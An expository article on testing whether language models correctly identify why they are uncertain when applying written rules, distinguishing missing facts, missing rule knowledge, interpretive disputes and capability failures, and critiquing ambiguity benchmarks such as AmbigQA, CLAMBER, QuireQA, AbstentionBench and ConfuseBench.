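# Measuring Whether Language Models Attribute Uncertainty to the Right Source

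## Three reasons a model can be unsure how a rule applies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now apply written rules, such as a shop's returns policy, a benefits regulation or an employer's expenses code, to particular cases. Sometimes a model cannot settle the case. Source attribution is what the model says or does to show why it can't, and a test of source attribution checks whether the reason it gives is the real one. Much earlier work did not test this. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that researchers have often treated refusal as a single generic "I don't know". This behaviour is usually called abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, whatever the reason.

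Suppose a shop accepts returns of "unused" goods within 30 days of delivery, and a customer who has worn a pair of shoes once, indoors, wants a refund. The model on the shop's help desk replies that it can't tell whether the refund is due. It may know that the shop's policy doesn't count trying shoes on indoors as use, but not know when the shoes arrived. In that case, it should ask the customer for the delivery date. Or it may have the date but not the definition of "unused", which is in a staff handbook it has never seen. It should then look up the definition, because the customer can't supply it. Or it may have the date and everything the shop has written, but find no definition of "unused", while experienced staff grant such refunds at one branch and refuse them at another. It should then refer the question to someone with the authority to decide what the word covers.

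The unknown delivery date is a missing case fact, which is a fact about the particular case that the rule requires and the model does not have. The unread handbook is missing rule knowledge, where a rule, definition or exception exists but the model neither remembers it nor has it in its context. The split between branches is an interpretive dispute, where competent interpreters have the facts and the rule text but still disagree on how the rule applies. Each cause has its own remedy, meaning the step that would remove the uncertainty. Using the wrong remedy can cause harm as well as waste time. For example, if the model asks the customer whether the shoes count as "unused", it lets the person who wants the refund settle a disputed question.

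An interpretive dispute is easy to confuse with question ambiguity, where a user's question has more than one reading, each with its own answer. A customer who bought shoes and boots and writes "Can I return them?" may mean either pair or both. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. In both cases, the user can resolve the doubt by briefly saying what they meant. Clarifying the question can't settle a dispute over what the shop's policy means by "unused", because the policy's meaning doesn't depend on the customer's intentions.

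*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) documents a dispute of this kind in τ³, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. One clause of the benchmark's booking policy doesn't specify whether an agent may cancel a reservation and rebook to get around a restriction. The benchmark's designers counted this workaround as correct in one task and incorrect in another, under the same clause. A model can therefore fail one of those tasks even if it reads the policy reasonably.

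In a capability failure, the model has everything it needs to work out the answer and still cannot. For example, if the shop stops the 30-day clock while a pair is away for repair, the model may have all the dates and still lose count. The remedy is more reasoning or a stronger model. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, identified such cases by giving a model each question along with documents that contained the answer, and attributing any wrong answers to limited capability. This is sensible for factual questions. It can mislead for rules, because a model that has the full text of a disputed rule may also miss the gold label (the answer a dataset counts as correct), and more reasoning would not fix that.

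### Why some disputes survive a careful reading

The standard account of such disputes comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy automobile. Hart argued that general words need a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with them at all. Around the core lies a penumbra of debatable cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Nobody can deduce the answer in these cases from the rule, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Legal philosophers call this feature of rules open texture. Shoes still in the box are in the core of "unused", and shoes worn to work for three weeks are clearly outside it. Shoes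 worn for one evening on the living-room carpet are in the penumbra, at least until the shop defines the term.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, doubted that the core cases were so clear. He imagined a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts how Fuller used the case to argue that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Whether or not Fuller was right, a case can look clear on the wording and still divide people once they think about what the rule is for, so a dictionary is a poor way to confirm that a test case is undisputed.

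The penumbra also changes as cases are decided. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes an account by the philosopher John Horty in which each court decision ranks the reasons for and against applying a word. If a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use, a later court must rule the same way on a motorized scooter that poses the same danger. The case of an ambulance remains open because it raises a reason the earlier court never weighed. Similarly, once the shoe shop's head office rules that indoor wear is acceptable, the dispute is settled, and a model that has not seen the ruling is now missing rule knowledge. The correct diagnosis has changed even though the shoes, the customer and the wording of the policy have not.

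### Why "data" and "model" uncertainty are too few classes

Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) translates these words as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". Aleatoric uncertainty comes from scatter or noise in the data, as with the next roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the learner does not know, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), describes it as the part that more data could in principle remove. Many authors call the two kinds data uncertainty and model uncertainty.

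A standard formula separates the two. Let x be the case, y the answer, and θ the parameters of a model, with several settings of θ plausible after training. Then:

H(y | x) = E[ H(y | x, θ) ] + I(y ; θ | x)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each plausible model, which counts as aleatoric. The second is how much the plausible models' predictions differ, which counts as epistemic. Suppose only two models are plausible, and they are equally likely. If one assigns a 100% chance that the shop owes a refund and the other assigns 0%, the total is one bit, all of it epistemic. If both assign 50%, the total is again one bit, but all of it is aleatoric.

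A missing delivery date and a dispute over what "unused" means can both produce that second pattern. The numbers are identical in the two cases, so you can't tell from them whether to write to the customer about the date or to head office about the word.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that a deployed language model is a single setting of θ. With no other setting to compare it with, the epistemic term is zero by construction, and all uncertainty is counted as aleatoric, including plain ignorance of a rule. Researchers work around this with stand-ins such as small ensembles. Definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner with two possible models left, one predicting yes with certainty and the other no. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement would put it at its maximum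 here, while those who define it by the number of models still possible would put it near zero, since only two remain.

The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also moves during a conversation. Before the model asks for the delivery date, its uncertainty is irreducible given the messages so far, but a follow-up question makes it reducible. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats the textbook example, in which two classes that overlap on one feature may separate once a second is added. The delivery date is an extra feature of this kind, but a ruling on what counts as "unused" is not a feature of the case, and a fuller description of the shoes won't supply it.

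Ren and colleagues replace the classical definitions with more practical ones. Their "data uncertainty" covers questions that have no unique objective answer because they are ambiguous or lack information. Their "model uncertainty" covers questions that have such an answer but exceed what the model can do unaided. This distinction matches the choice between asking for clarification and using a tool, but it is too coarse for rules. The missing date and the disputed word both count as data uncertainty, although the customer can supply the date and only the policy's owner can settle the word. An unread definition and a mistake in counting days both count as model uncertainty, although looking things up helps only with the definition.

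A longer list of sources of uncertainty can still leave out disputes over what a rule means. Lin and colleagues distinguish five sources in AI agents: unclear instructions, missing knowledge, unreliable tools, errors that build up over many steps, and false agreement between agents. They give responses for each, but the closest they come to such a dispute is an instruction with several valid readings, for which the response is to ask the user.

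Organization theory has called the missing category "equivocality" since the 1970s. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, uses Karl Weick's distinction between uncertainty, where people lack information, and equivocality, where they hold conflicting interpretations of the same information and more data does not help. Li concludes that AI cannot help when the main obstacle is conflicting interpretation. That seems too strong, because a model that may have no authority to settle a dispute can still recognize it, set out the competing interpretations and send them to someone who has that authority.

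### What a test has to show

First, a model must express uncertainty when the case warrants it, and only then. Answers that change between runs can signal a problem, but they are a poor substitute for stating the uncertainty. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark of real-world ambiguity in retail policies, includes a check in which each model handled the same cases three times. On one type of ambiguity, pairs of runs agreed 60.0% of the time for GPT-4.1 and only 35.3% for GPT-5. A customer sees only one run, which may sound confident, and can't tell that another run might have given a different answer.

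When the model does hesitate, it must name the right cause. Ren and colleagues asked models which phrase an editor had removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. The question is obscure but well defined, yet models that lacked the answer frequently called it vague. They were right to abstain but gave the wrong reason. A model's behavior may also differ from what it can say when questioned. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked the question itself. A test therefore has to specify whether it scores what the model says about the question or how it responds to it.

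Finally, the diagnosis must change when the cause changes. A model might habitually report a dispute whenever a returns policy contains the word "unused", and it would be right every time the dispute was real. To expose this habit, an evaluator needs a matched item family, which is a set of versions of one case that differ only in what makes it uncertain. A related check is to supply the remedy for the diagnosed cause and see whether the uncertainty falls. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that clarifying a question lowered a model's uncertainty most when the diagnosis was question ambiguity and least when it was a knowledge gap. For Llama3-8B on one set of ambiguous questions, the measured uncertainty fell by 37%, from 1.869 to 1.176.

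Scores for naming the cause usually rest on precision, recall and F1. Imagine 60 cases, 20 for each cause, with these results:

| True cause | Model: missing fact | Model: missing rule knowledge | Model: dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing case fact | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Missing rule knowledge | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Interpretive dispute | 3 | 2 | 15 |

Precision is the share of the model's diagnoses of a given cause that are correct. The model diagnosed a dispute 30 times and was right 15 times, so its precision on disputes is 0.50. Recall is the share of true cases that the model identified. It identified 15 of the 20 true disputes, so its recall is 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.60 here, and it is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

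High recall alone proves little, since a model that always answers "dispute" catches every dispute. Its precision would be 0.33 and its F1 would be 0.50, which can look respectable. Meta's Llama-3-70B came close to this pattern on Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which has 650 questions, 250 of them ambiguous. For the "ambiguous" label, its recall was 0.97 and its precision 0.39, giving an F1 of about 0.56. Its recall on capability failures was 0.02. Labeling all 650 questions "ambiguous" would give about the same F1 for ambiguity.

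## What datasets of ambiguous questions can and cannot show

Liu and colleagues took some of their benchmark's ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset that several later datasets also reuse. Such datasets offer thousands of questions that people have already labeled, but the label "ambiguous" is too broad for testing source attribution. It can mean that a question has two readings, leaves out a fact, or mentions something that wasn't in the model's training data, and these problems don't all have the same remedy.

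### AmbigQA: several answers in Wikipedia

Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built AmbigQA from NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google and that have short answers in Wikipedia. They hired crowdworkers to search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of these questions. When workers found more than one answer, they rewrote the question once for each, changing as few words as possible, so that every rewrite had a single answer. One of the questions asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. Kirchhof and colleagues treated the country as the unclear part, but the workers found a different ambiguity. The film premiered at a London cinema on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November, so the workers wrote one question about the premiere and one about the release.

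For the dataset's development and test sets, two workers annotated each question, and a third reviewed their answers unless the two annotations matched exactly. For the training set, one worker annotated each question without review.

| Portion | Questions | Share with more than one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 47% |
| Development | 2,002 | 51% |
| Test | 2,004 | 56% |

The paper's headline finding is that over half of NQ-Open questions are ambiguous. That holds for the development and test portions, but the share across all 14,042 questions is about 49%. Min and colleagues think the training figure is lower because a single worker misses some answers. The test figure is higher at least partly because of how questions were selected. NQ-Open included a question if at least one earlier annotator had found a short answer to it, and test questions had five earlier annotators while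 the others had one. If each annotator had a 50% chance of finding an answer to a question, that question had a 50% chance of entering the development portion and a 97% chance of entering the test portion. The test portion therefore has more of the difficult questions.

A question with a single answer in the training portion may still be ambiguous, because only one person looked for other answers and may have stopped too soon. An evaluator who needs questions that are definitely unambiguous should take them from the reviewed portions, though the workers often disagreed there too. Scoring one worker's list of answers against the other's gave an F1 of 0.61, and reviewers changed something in 24% of cases. The reviewed answers look better, with an F1 of 0.89 between the workers and two of the paper's authors on 50 of them.

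Much of the ambiguity becomes apparent only when someone looks up the facts. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from the question alone whether it was ambiguous. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. This complicates source attribution, because a model that answers "16 November 2001" may not have noticed that "come out" has two senses, or it may never have known about the London premiere. The gold label is question ambiguity in both cases, but in the second the mistake comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. Giving the model the relevant Wikipedia passages along with the question largely rules out the second explanation.

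In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity was which event the question was about (39%), as when two characters in a television series marry informally in one season and legally in another. The next most common were unclear properties (27%) and people or things that share a name (23%).

AmbigQA contains no disputes because its instructions let workers skip questions that Wikipedia didn't answer or that were ill-formed, "too subjective or too ambiguous". That is sensible for a dataset of factual questions, but it excluded the questions most like interpretive disputes. A high score on AmbigQA therefore can't show that a model distinguishes question ambiguity from a dispute.

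The dataset's name can also mislead researchers. In *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2024) tested two OpenAI models on 1,000 random questions from the training portion and described them all as ambiguous. By their own count, 879 of the questions had one answer. Min and colleagues' figures imply about 530, so that count may be wrong, but by either count a large share of the questions had no second answer on record.

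AmbigQA asks a model to list every answer, which a help desk should not do. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) adds a clarifying question to 5,653 of the ambiguous questions. Each clarifying question gives a category and a set of options, such as "Which version: the 2002 film, the book, or the musical?" A language model wrote the drafts, and human editors revised 72% of them. The editors also marked 1.5% of the original questions as not ambiguous. When three people compared the two approaches on each of 100 questions, the majority preferred a clarifying question for 59 and a list of answers for 33.

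### CLAMBER: eight categories, one label

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) built *CLAMBER* to cover more kinds of ambiguity than AmbigQA does. They assembled about 12,000 items, mostly by adapting existing datasets, and sorted them into three dimensions and eight categories.

| Dimension | Category | Example | Source | Ambiguous items | Unambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | The habitat of an invented species | ALCUNA | 684 | 547 |
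| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | A sorting task whose examples fit two rules | AmbiTask | 600 | 600 |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | "Source of Nile", a river's origin or a board game | AmbER, AmbiPun | 815 | 921 |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | When "he" landed on the moon | AmbiCoref | 400 | 400 |
| Aleatoric output | Whom | Gifts for "my mother" | AmbigQA, Dolly | 762 | 3,884 (shared) |
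| Aleatoric output | When | Argentina's goals in "the World Cup" | AmbigQA, Dolly | 779 | (same 3,884) |
| Aleatoric output | Where | How to reach New York | AmbigQA, Dolly | 487 | (same 3,884) |
| Aleatoric output | What | Who played a character in a title with several versions | AmbigQA, Dolly | 1,255 | (same 3,884) |

Each item is labeled "ambiguous" or "unambiguous", and the ambiguous ones also have a clarifying question. Four language experts judged each item, and a fifth reconciled their verdicts. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed 400 items, 50 from each category, and found 92.4% of the labels correct. This suggests that most labels follow Zhang and colleagues' definitions, but it doesn't show whether those definitions group the right things together.

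The label "ambiguous" is most clearly wrong in the Unfamiliar category. It draws on ALCUNA, a dataset of artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones. Zhang and colleagues labeled questions about the artificial entities "ambiguous" and questions about real ones "unambiguous". One item asks for the latitude of the habitat of "inyidiidae". The question has only one reading, but the model doesn't know about the creature. The gold response asks the user for more information about "inyidiidae", but the user is presumably asking because they don't know much about it either. The natural remedy is to look it up.

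The prompts made this worse because they gave a model that correctly identified a gap in its own knowledge no way to report it. Zhang and colleagues told each model either to answer or to ask a clarifying question, and prescribed the opening words for both. The category's definition also covers a different problem. Their example is a request for the price of a "Samsung Chromecast", where the user has probably mixed up two products and can easily say which one they want.

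The Contradiction category is a form of question ambiguity, though it looks more like an interpretive dispute. A typical task says to output X if a sentence contains a certain category, without saying which category, and Y otherwise. In the examples, a critic in a restaurant gets X and a butterfly in a river gets Y. A boar in a theater should then get Y if the category is people, but X if it is indoor places. All the evidence is in the task and both rules fit it, but whoever set the task can settle the matter by saying which rule they had in mind. A model could also learn to separate the ambiguous items from the unambiguous ones by their wording, because the templates for the ambiguous items list two possible categories, while the templates for the unambiguous items name only one.

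The last four categories all concern missing elements, but of two kinds. Someone who asks how to reach New York has left out their starting point, a fact about their situation and so close to a missing case fact. Someone who asks about "the World Cup" has not said which tournament they mean, which is question ambiguity. Asking the user works for both, so the two kinds need to be separated by hand only if a test scores the stated cause, not just the remedy.

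These four categories also share one pool of 3,884 unambiguous questions, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to write unambiguous questions specific to each category. The New York question, for example, has no matching version that states a starting point. Without such pairs, a model may label questions correctly by using some other difference between the ambiguous and unambiguous questions, such as topic or style.

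The shared pool also affects the scores. In the test sample, each of these categories had 200 ambiguous questions and 800 unambiguous ones, so a model that always answers "ambiguous" scores 20%. Llama 2 70B, prompted without examples or step-by-step reasoning, scored about 21% in all four. In the Semantic category, where the two labels are equally common, it scored exactly 50%. Always answering "ambiguous" would produce almost the same scores, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the smaller models called most questions ambiguous.

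The results are now mainly of historical interest. The best model tested, the original ChatGPT, averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. One finding from Zhang and colleagues' error analysis may still be relevant. They examined 50 unhelpful clarifying questions from each category, and in the missing-element categories an average of 52% were about the wrong aspect of the user's question. In those cases, ChatGPT had detected that something was missing but had not identified what, and scoring with a binary label gives full credit for that.

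### Different answers that do not conflict

In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (August 2026), Lee, Park and colleagues object to treating varied answers as a sign of ambiguity. They call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers to "Where is the Colosseum?", so that question isn't ambiguous by this definition. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because its valid answers, Tbilisi and Atlanta, can't both be right about the same Georgia.

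Lee and colleagues applied this test to a sample of AmbigQA questions, after dropping those whose answers change over time. They relabeled 206 ambiguous questions as unambiguous and made the opposite change to 15. Their totals imply that about 605 of the questions were originally labeled ambiguous, so roughly a third lost that label. One of these asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its "different" answers were a peak, a state and a country. Lee and colleagues also treat a band and its vocalist as compatible answers to who sings a song, whereas Min and colleagues use such a pair to illustrate ambiguity. The new labels seem fairly reliable, since two of the authors independently labeled 150 questions and agreed on 88%.

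The resulting dataset, QuireQA, has 4,703 questions in four classes:

- **Surface-detectable ambiguity** (1,512 questions) is visible in the wording, as in "what is the" or "who sings this".
- **Knowledge-dependent ambiguity** (737) occurs in well-formed questions, such as the one about Georgia.
- **Closed unambiguous** questions (1,458) have one answer or a limited set of compatible ones.
- **Open unambiguous** questions (996) allow many compatible answers, as when someone wants advice on organizing a desk.

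Despite its name, "knowledge-dependent" ambiguity is still ambiguity in the question, and the remedy is still to ask the user. A model needs knowledge to notice the ambiguity. For example, someone who has never heard of the country of Georgia will answer "Atlanta" without any doubt when asked for the capital of Georgia.

Lee and colleagues built a detector, ARCHIVE, based on conflict between possible answers. A small classifier first uses the question alone to pick out cases that are detectable from the wording. For the rest, a language model generates possible answers over five calls, and the system keeps ten, repeating some if there are too few. Another model compares every pair and estimates whether one answer implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A final classifier uses the comparisons and the question to choose among the remaining three classes.

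The language model may invent a false answer, creating a conflict that doesn't reflect real ambiguity. During training, Lee and colleagues therefore added a false answer to each list and penalized the classifier if its prediction changed. The classifier can learn to ignore a lone false answer because its contradictions appear in just one row and one column of the grid, while real ambiguity divides the answers into conflicting groups and spreads contradictions across the grid.

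With Qwen2.5-14B as the language model, and relevant passages supplied where available, ARCHIVE reached an average F1 of 0.86 over the four classes. The same model reached 0.77 when given the definitions and examples in a prompt. ARCHIVE's F1 varied widely by class. It was above 0.99 for surface-detectable ambiguity, 0.95 for open questions, 0.82 for closed questions and only 0.66 for knowledge-dependent ambiguity.

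I would discount the two highest scores, because

 

class and source nearly coincide in QuireQA. All the surface-detectable questions come from one log of web searches, and they make up 94% of what the dataset takes from it. Of the open questions, 95% come from Dolly, a collection of instructions that people wrote for training chatbots. A classifier could do well on both classes by recognizing the style of the source. The closed and knowledge-dependent questions come largely from the same two datasets, AmbigQA and AmbER, so that shortcut is less useful for them, and their lower scores are probably more informative.

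On short factual questions, ARCHIVE's F1 for ambiguity with Qwen rose from 0.61 without supporting text to 0.77 when Lee and colleagues supplied relevant Wikipedia passages. This is the most useful result for source attribution, because it shows that a good part of the apparent failure to recognize ambiguity was a lack of knowledge, as the Harry Potter case suggests.

Checking whether a model's answers conflict is a better test of ambiguity than checking how varied they are, but it cannot show why the model is uncertain about a rule. A model might propose both "the refund is due" and "the refund is not due" because a date is missing, because it has not read the handbook, or because branches are split. The grid, like the entropy figures, could look the same in all three cases. QuireQA does not help separate these causes, since Lee and colleagues excluded questions that depend on facts about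 the user, such as "What's my IP address?"

### AbstentionBench: reasons on file, but no score for them

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, and tested 20 models on them. They grouped the datasets into six scenarios:

- The answer is unknown to anyone.
- The question rests on a false premise.
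- The model's information may be out of date.
- The answer depends on personal viewpoint.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intent is unclear.

The last two roughly match the distinction between a missing case fact and question ambiguity, which CLAMBER does not clearly separate. In one of the paper's examples, a dog owner has a prescription of 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give. The context doesn't include the dog's weight, but the owner can supply it.

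The scoring ignores all this. Each item has only a yes-or-no label for whether the model should abstain, and a small language model judges whether the response did. The responses "How much does the dog weigh?", "I don't know this drug" and "Vets disagree about the dose" could all count as abstaining, although only the first identifies the problem. The judge's instructions say that an abstention should "ideally" point to the source of the uncertainty, but the judge outputs only "Yes" or "No". Its verdicts matched human ones 88% of the time. Its prompt also includes whether abstention was correct, which could bias it.

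The best-known result concerns training models to reason at length before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The table shows how often each model abstained on questions that called for abstention, averaged over the datasets.

| Ordinary model | Abstained | Reasoning version | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 46% |
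| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 | 43% |

The average drop is 24 percentage points, which the paper reports as 24%. Both reasoning versions were more accurate on questions that did have answers. Two pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025 are weak evidence about reasoning training in general, and OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, abstained on 66% of the questions. We also can't tell from the drop which diagnoses the models lost the ability to make. The reasoning text often expressed uncertainty that the final answer left out, so some of the models may have noticed a problem and answered anyway.

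Performance also varied greatly with the reason for abstaining. Models scored almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, and close to zero on a set of medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all information about the patient. An average over such different tasks is weak evidence of whether a model will ask for a missing delivery date.

The scenario labels could be a starting point for scoring whether a model identifies the right cause of uncertainty, but AbstentionBench assigns them to whole datasets or subsets rather than to individual questions. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios overlap. ALCUNA shows how much a label depends on who assigns it. AbstentionBench classifies ALCUNA's unanswerable questions as lacking context, while CLAMBER classifies questions about ALCUNA's invented species as ambiguous.

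### What each dataset can supply

An evaluator can still save a good deal of work by reusing these datasets, provided the labels are changed to match the causes.

| Dataset | What it can supply | Work needed first |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Question ambiguity, with a rewritten question as the unambiguous twin | Remove questions whose answers don't conflict; add the Wikipedia passages |
| CLAMBER, Lexical and Semantic | Question ambiguity that depends on a word or pronoun | Check that the unambiguous version differs in nothing else |
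| CLAMBER, Unfamiliar | Missing knowledge | Relabel; write a reference page for each invented entity, so that looking it up can work |
| QuireQA, open questions | Controls with many compatible answers | Check that a model can't recognize them by style |
| AbstentionBench, questions with context removed | Missing case facts, with the original as the answerable twin | Check that the deleted text is really needed, and record what the model should ask for |

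The clarifying questions from *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* can serve as gold remedies for the AmbigQA items. QuireQA's open questions can expose a model that reports a dispute whenever it can generate several answers, because it will do so even when asked for advice on organizing a desk, where there is nothing to dispute. All these datasets are public, so the items may have appeared in a model's training data. Kirichenko and colleagues note that this had already happened with part of one dataset in their collection.

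Interpretive disputes are much harder to find in existing datasets. The closest are two sets in AbstentionBench, one of moral dilemmas without a generally accepted choice and one of controversial questions. They can test whether a model notices that people disagree, but not whether it traces the disagreement to the wording of a rule and refers it to whoever may settle it. The model is given no written rule to apply, and no authority can settle a moral dilemma.

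## Benchmarks that ask a model why it is uncertain

The labels in most datasets of ambiguous questions describe the question, so they don't show why a particular model failed on it. Numerical uncertainty scores don't show this either. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) introduces a dataset sorted by source of uncertainty and finds that many scoring methods work well when the only source is a gap in the model's knowledge, but get worse or become misleading when there are others. Two benchmarks prompt the model for the reason directly. In ConfuseBench, by Liu and colleagues, the model chooses a remedy. In UA-Bench, by Ren and colleagues, it either answers or states whether the question or its own ability is the problem.

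### ConfuseBench: choosing a remedy

ConfuseBench has three labels. "Document scarcity" means the model lacks factual information that a document could supply, so it is the closest of the three to missing rule knowledge. "Limited capability" corresponds to capability failure. "Query ambiguity" covers both question ambiguity and missing case facts, because the instructions for writing these items allow either making a detail vague or deleting it.

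The questions come from five datasets: HotpotQA and AmbigQA for factual questions, ExpertQA and TechQA for requests to an assistant, and ToolBench for choosing software tools. Liu and colleagues made most of the labels by experiment:

1. They gave a model a question and documents containing the answer. If it still failed, the label was limited capability.
2. If it succeeded, they threw out some of those documents at random and retrieved others. If it now failed, the label was document scarcity.
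3. To create ambiguity, they had GPT-4o turn a clear question into a graph of entities and relations, remove or alter part of the graph, and write the result out as a vaguer question. If the model failed on the vague version but succeeded after a clarification, the label was ambiguity.

The researchers skipped the third step for the ambiguous AmbigQA questions, which already had labels. The process produced about 6,400 candidates. From each dataset, the researchers hand-picked 50 cases of document scarcity, 50 of ambiguity and 30 of limited capability, for a total of 650 across all the datasets.

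Labels made this way have an advantage over labels assigned by reading the question. For document scarcity and most of the ambiguous items, the model answered correctly when it had the missing information, so the remedy is known to work. The capability label lacks this support because nobody checked that more reasoning would lead to the right answer, even though a model has to choose more reasoning to score the point. A question with an error in its gold answer would also get the capability label.

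The capability label is also specific to the model that failed the question. Liu and colleagues say they therefore exclude any case that the tested model can already answer. But each dataset contributes 130 cases, and all 30 accuracy scores in their main results are whole multiples of 1/130, which suggests that every model was scored on every case. If so, a strong model could lose points for not saying that a question was beyond its ability, even though it could answer it.

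Each model received the question and the documents and chose whether to search for more documents, ask the user, or think step by step. It chose twice, and a third time if the first two choices differed.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall, document scarcity | Recall, ambiguity | Recall, limited capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55.2% | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
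| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.9% | 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.4% | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 40.8% | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 38.5% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row shows the baseline of always giving the same answer, which is correct 50 times out of 130, or 38.5%. Llama-3-70B beat this baseline by about two percentage points, but on ExpertQA it only matched it.

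Even these margins may be too large. Because the number of cases with each label is fixed, accuracy can be calculated from the recalls. GPT-4o's recalls imply 0.19 × 250 + 0.76 × 250 + 0.20 × 150, or about 268 correct answers out of 650, which is 41% rather than the reported 49%. Qwen2.5-72B's imply 46% rather than 55%. The paper doesn't explain the gap. It also reports a weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the three labels in proportion to their size and is harder to inflate with a constant answer. Always choosing "ambiguous" would score 0.21. Llama-3-70B scored 0.23, GPT-4o 0.34 and Qwen2.5-72B 0.47.

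### Why the models kept choosing "ambiguous"

One of the paper's examples is a request for the best yoga class in New York, accompanied by a document about classes in London. The request is clear and the document is useless, but a model may respond with a question about whether the user meant London. Liu and colleagues think the model gives more weight to the document than to the question, and so tries to adjust the request to fit the document. They also compare the low recall on capability to overconfidence, since a model that rarely answers "I don't know" may just as rarely answer "I can't work this out".

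The wording of the prompt probably contributed. It warns the model that the question might be ambiguous and that the documents might be unsatisfactory, then asks why the question is hard. It never suggests that the difficulty might lie with the model, and it offers the third option only "if deeper thinking is required". The model also can't simply answer the question. *Knowing but Not Showing* found nearly the opposite behavior when models could respond freely, as most of them almost never asked for clarification of an unambiguous question when given context. ConfuseBench's forced choice measures which explanation a model selects after being told that there is a problem, so an evaluator shouldn't infer from it that a help-desk model will ask customers too many questions.

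That preference isn't very stable. Liu and colleagues reran the test with three examples in the prompt, one for each remedy. GPT-4o's score rose from 49% to 57% and Mistral-7B's from 45% to 54%, but Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 55% to 50%, and Llama-3-70B's dropped just below the constant-answer baseline. On ToolBench alone, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 70% to 38%. According to the researchers, the examples steered some models toward particular labels. All six models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but prompt sensitivity is worth checking in any test of this design.

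The paper also proposes a fix. The model first writes the follow-up question it most needs answered, then diagnoses that question instead of the original. If the follow-up has one objective answer, the model should search. If several answers would be acceptable, it should ask the user. If the follow-up only restates the original question, the model probably hasn't understood the problem and should think further. To tell these apart in hard cases, the system supplies an answer to the follow-up and asks the model for a different one. If the follow-up is "Which city are you referring to?" and the supplied answer is "New York", the model can easily offer London. But if the follow-up asks for yoga classes in New York, the model will probably repeat the supplied answer because it knows no other.

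The full procedure raised reported accuracy from 49% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 55% for Llama-3-70B. But GPT-4o's recall on document scarcity rose from 0.19 to 0.62 while its recall on ambiguity fell from 0.76 to 0.36, so the procedure partly shifted its bias from ambiguity toward document scarcity. The new recalls imply an accuracy of about 45% rather than the reported 61%, and a much smaller gain. Llama-3-70B still recognized only 7% of the capability cases.

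Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to write better follow-up questions, rewarding questions whose replies led to a correct final answer. GPT-4o's diagnoses were as accurate with these questions as with its own.

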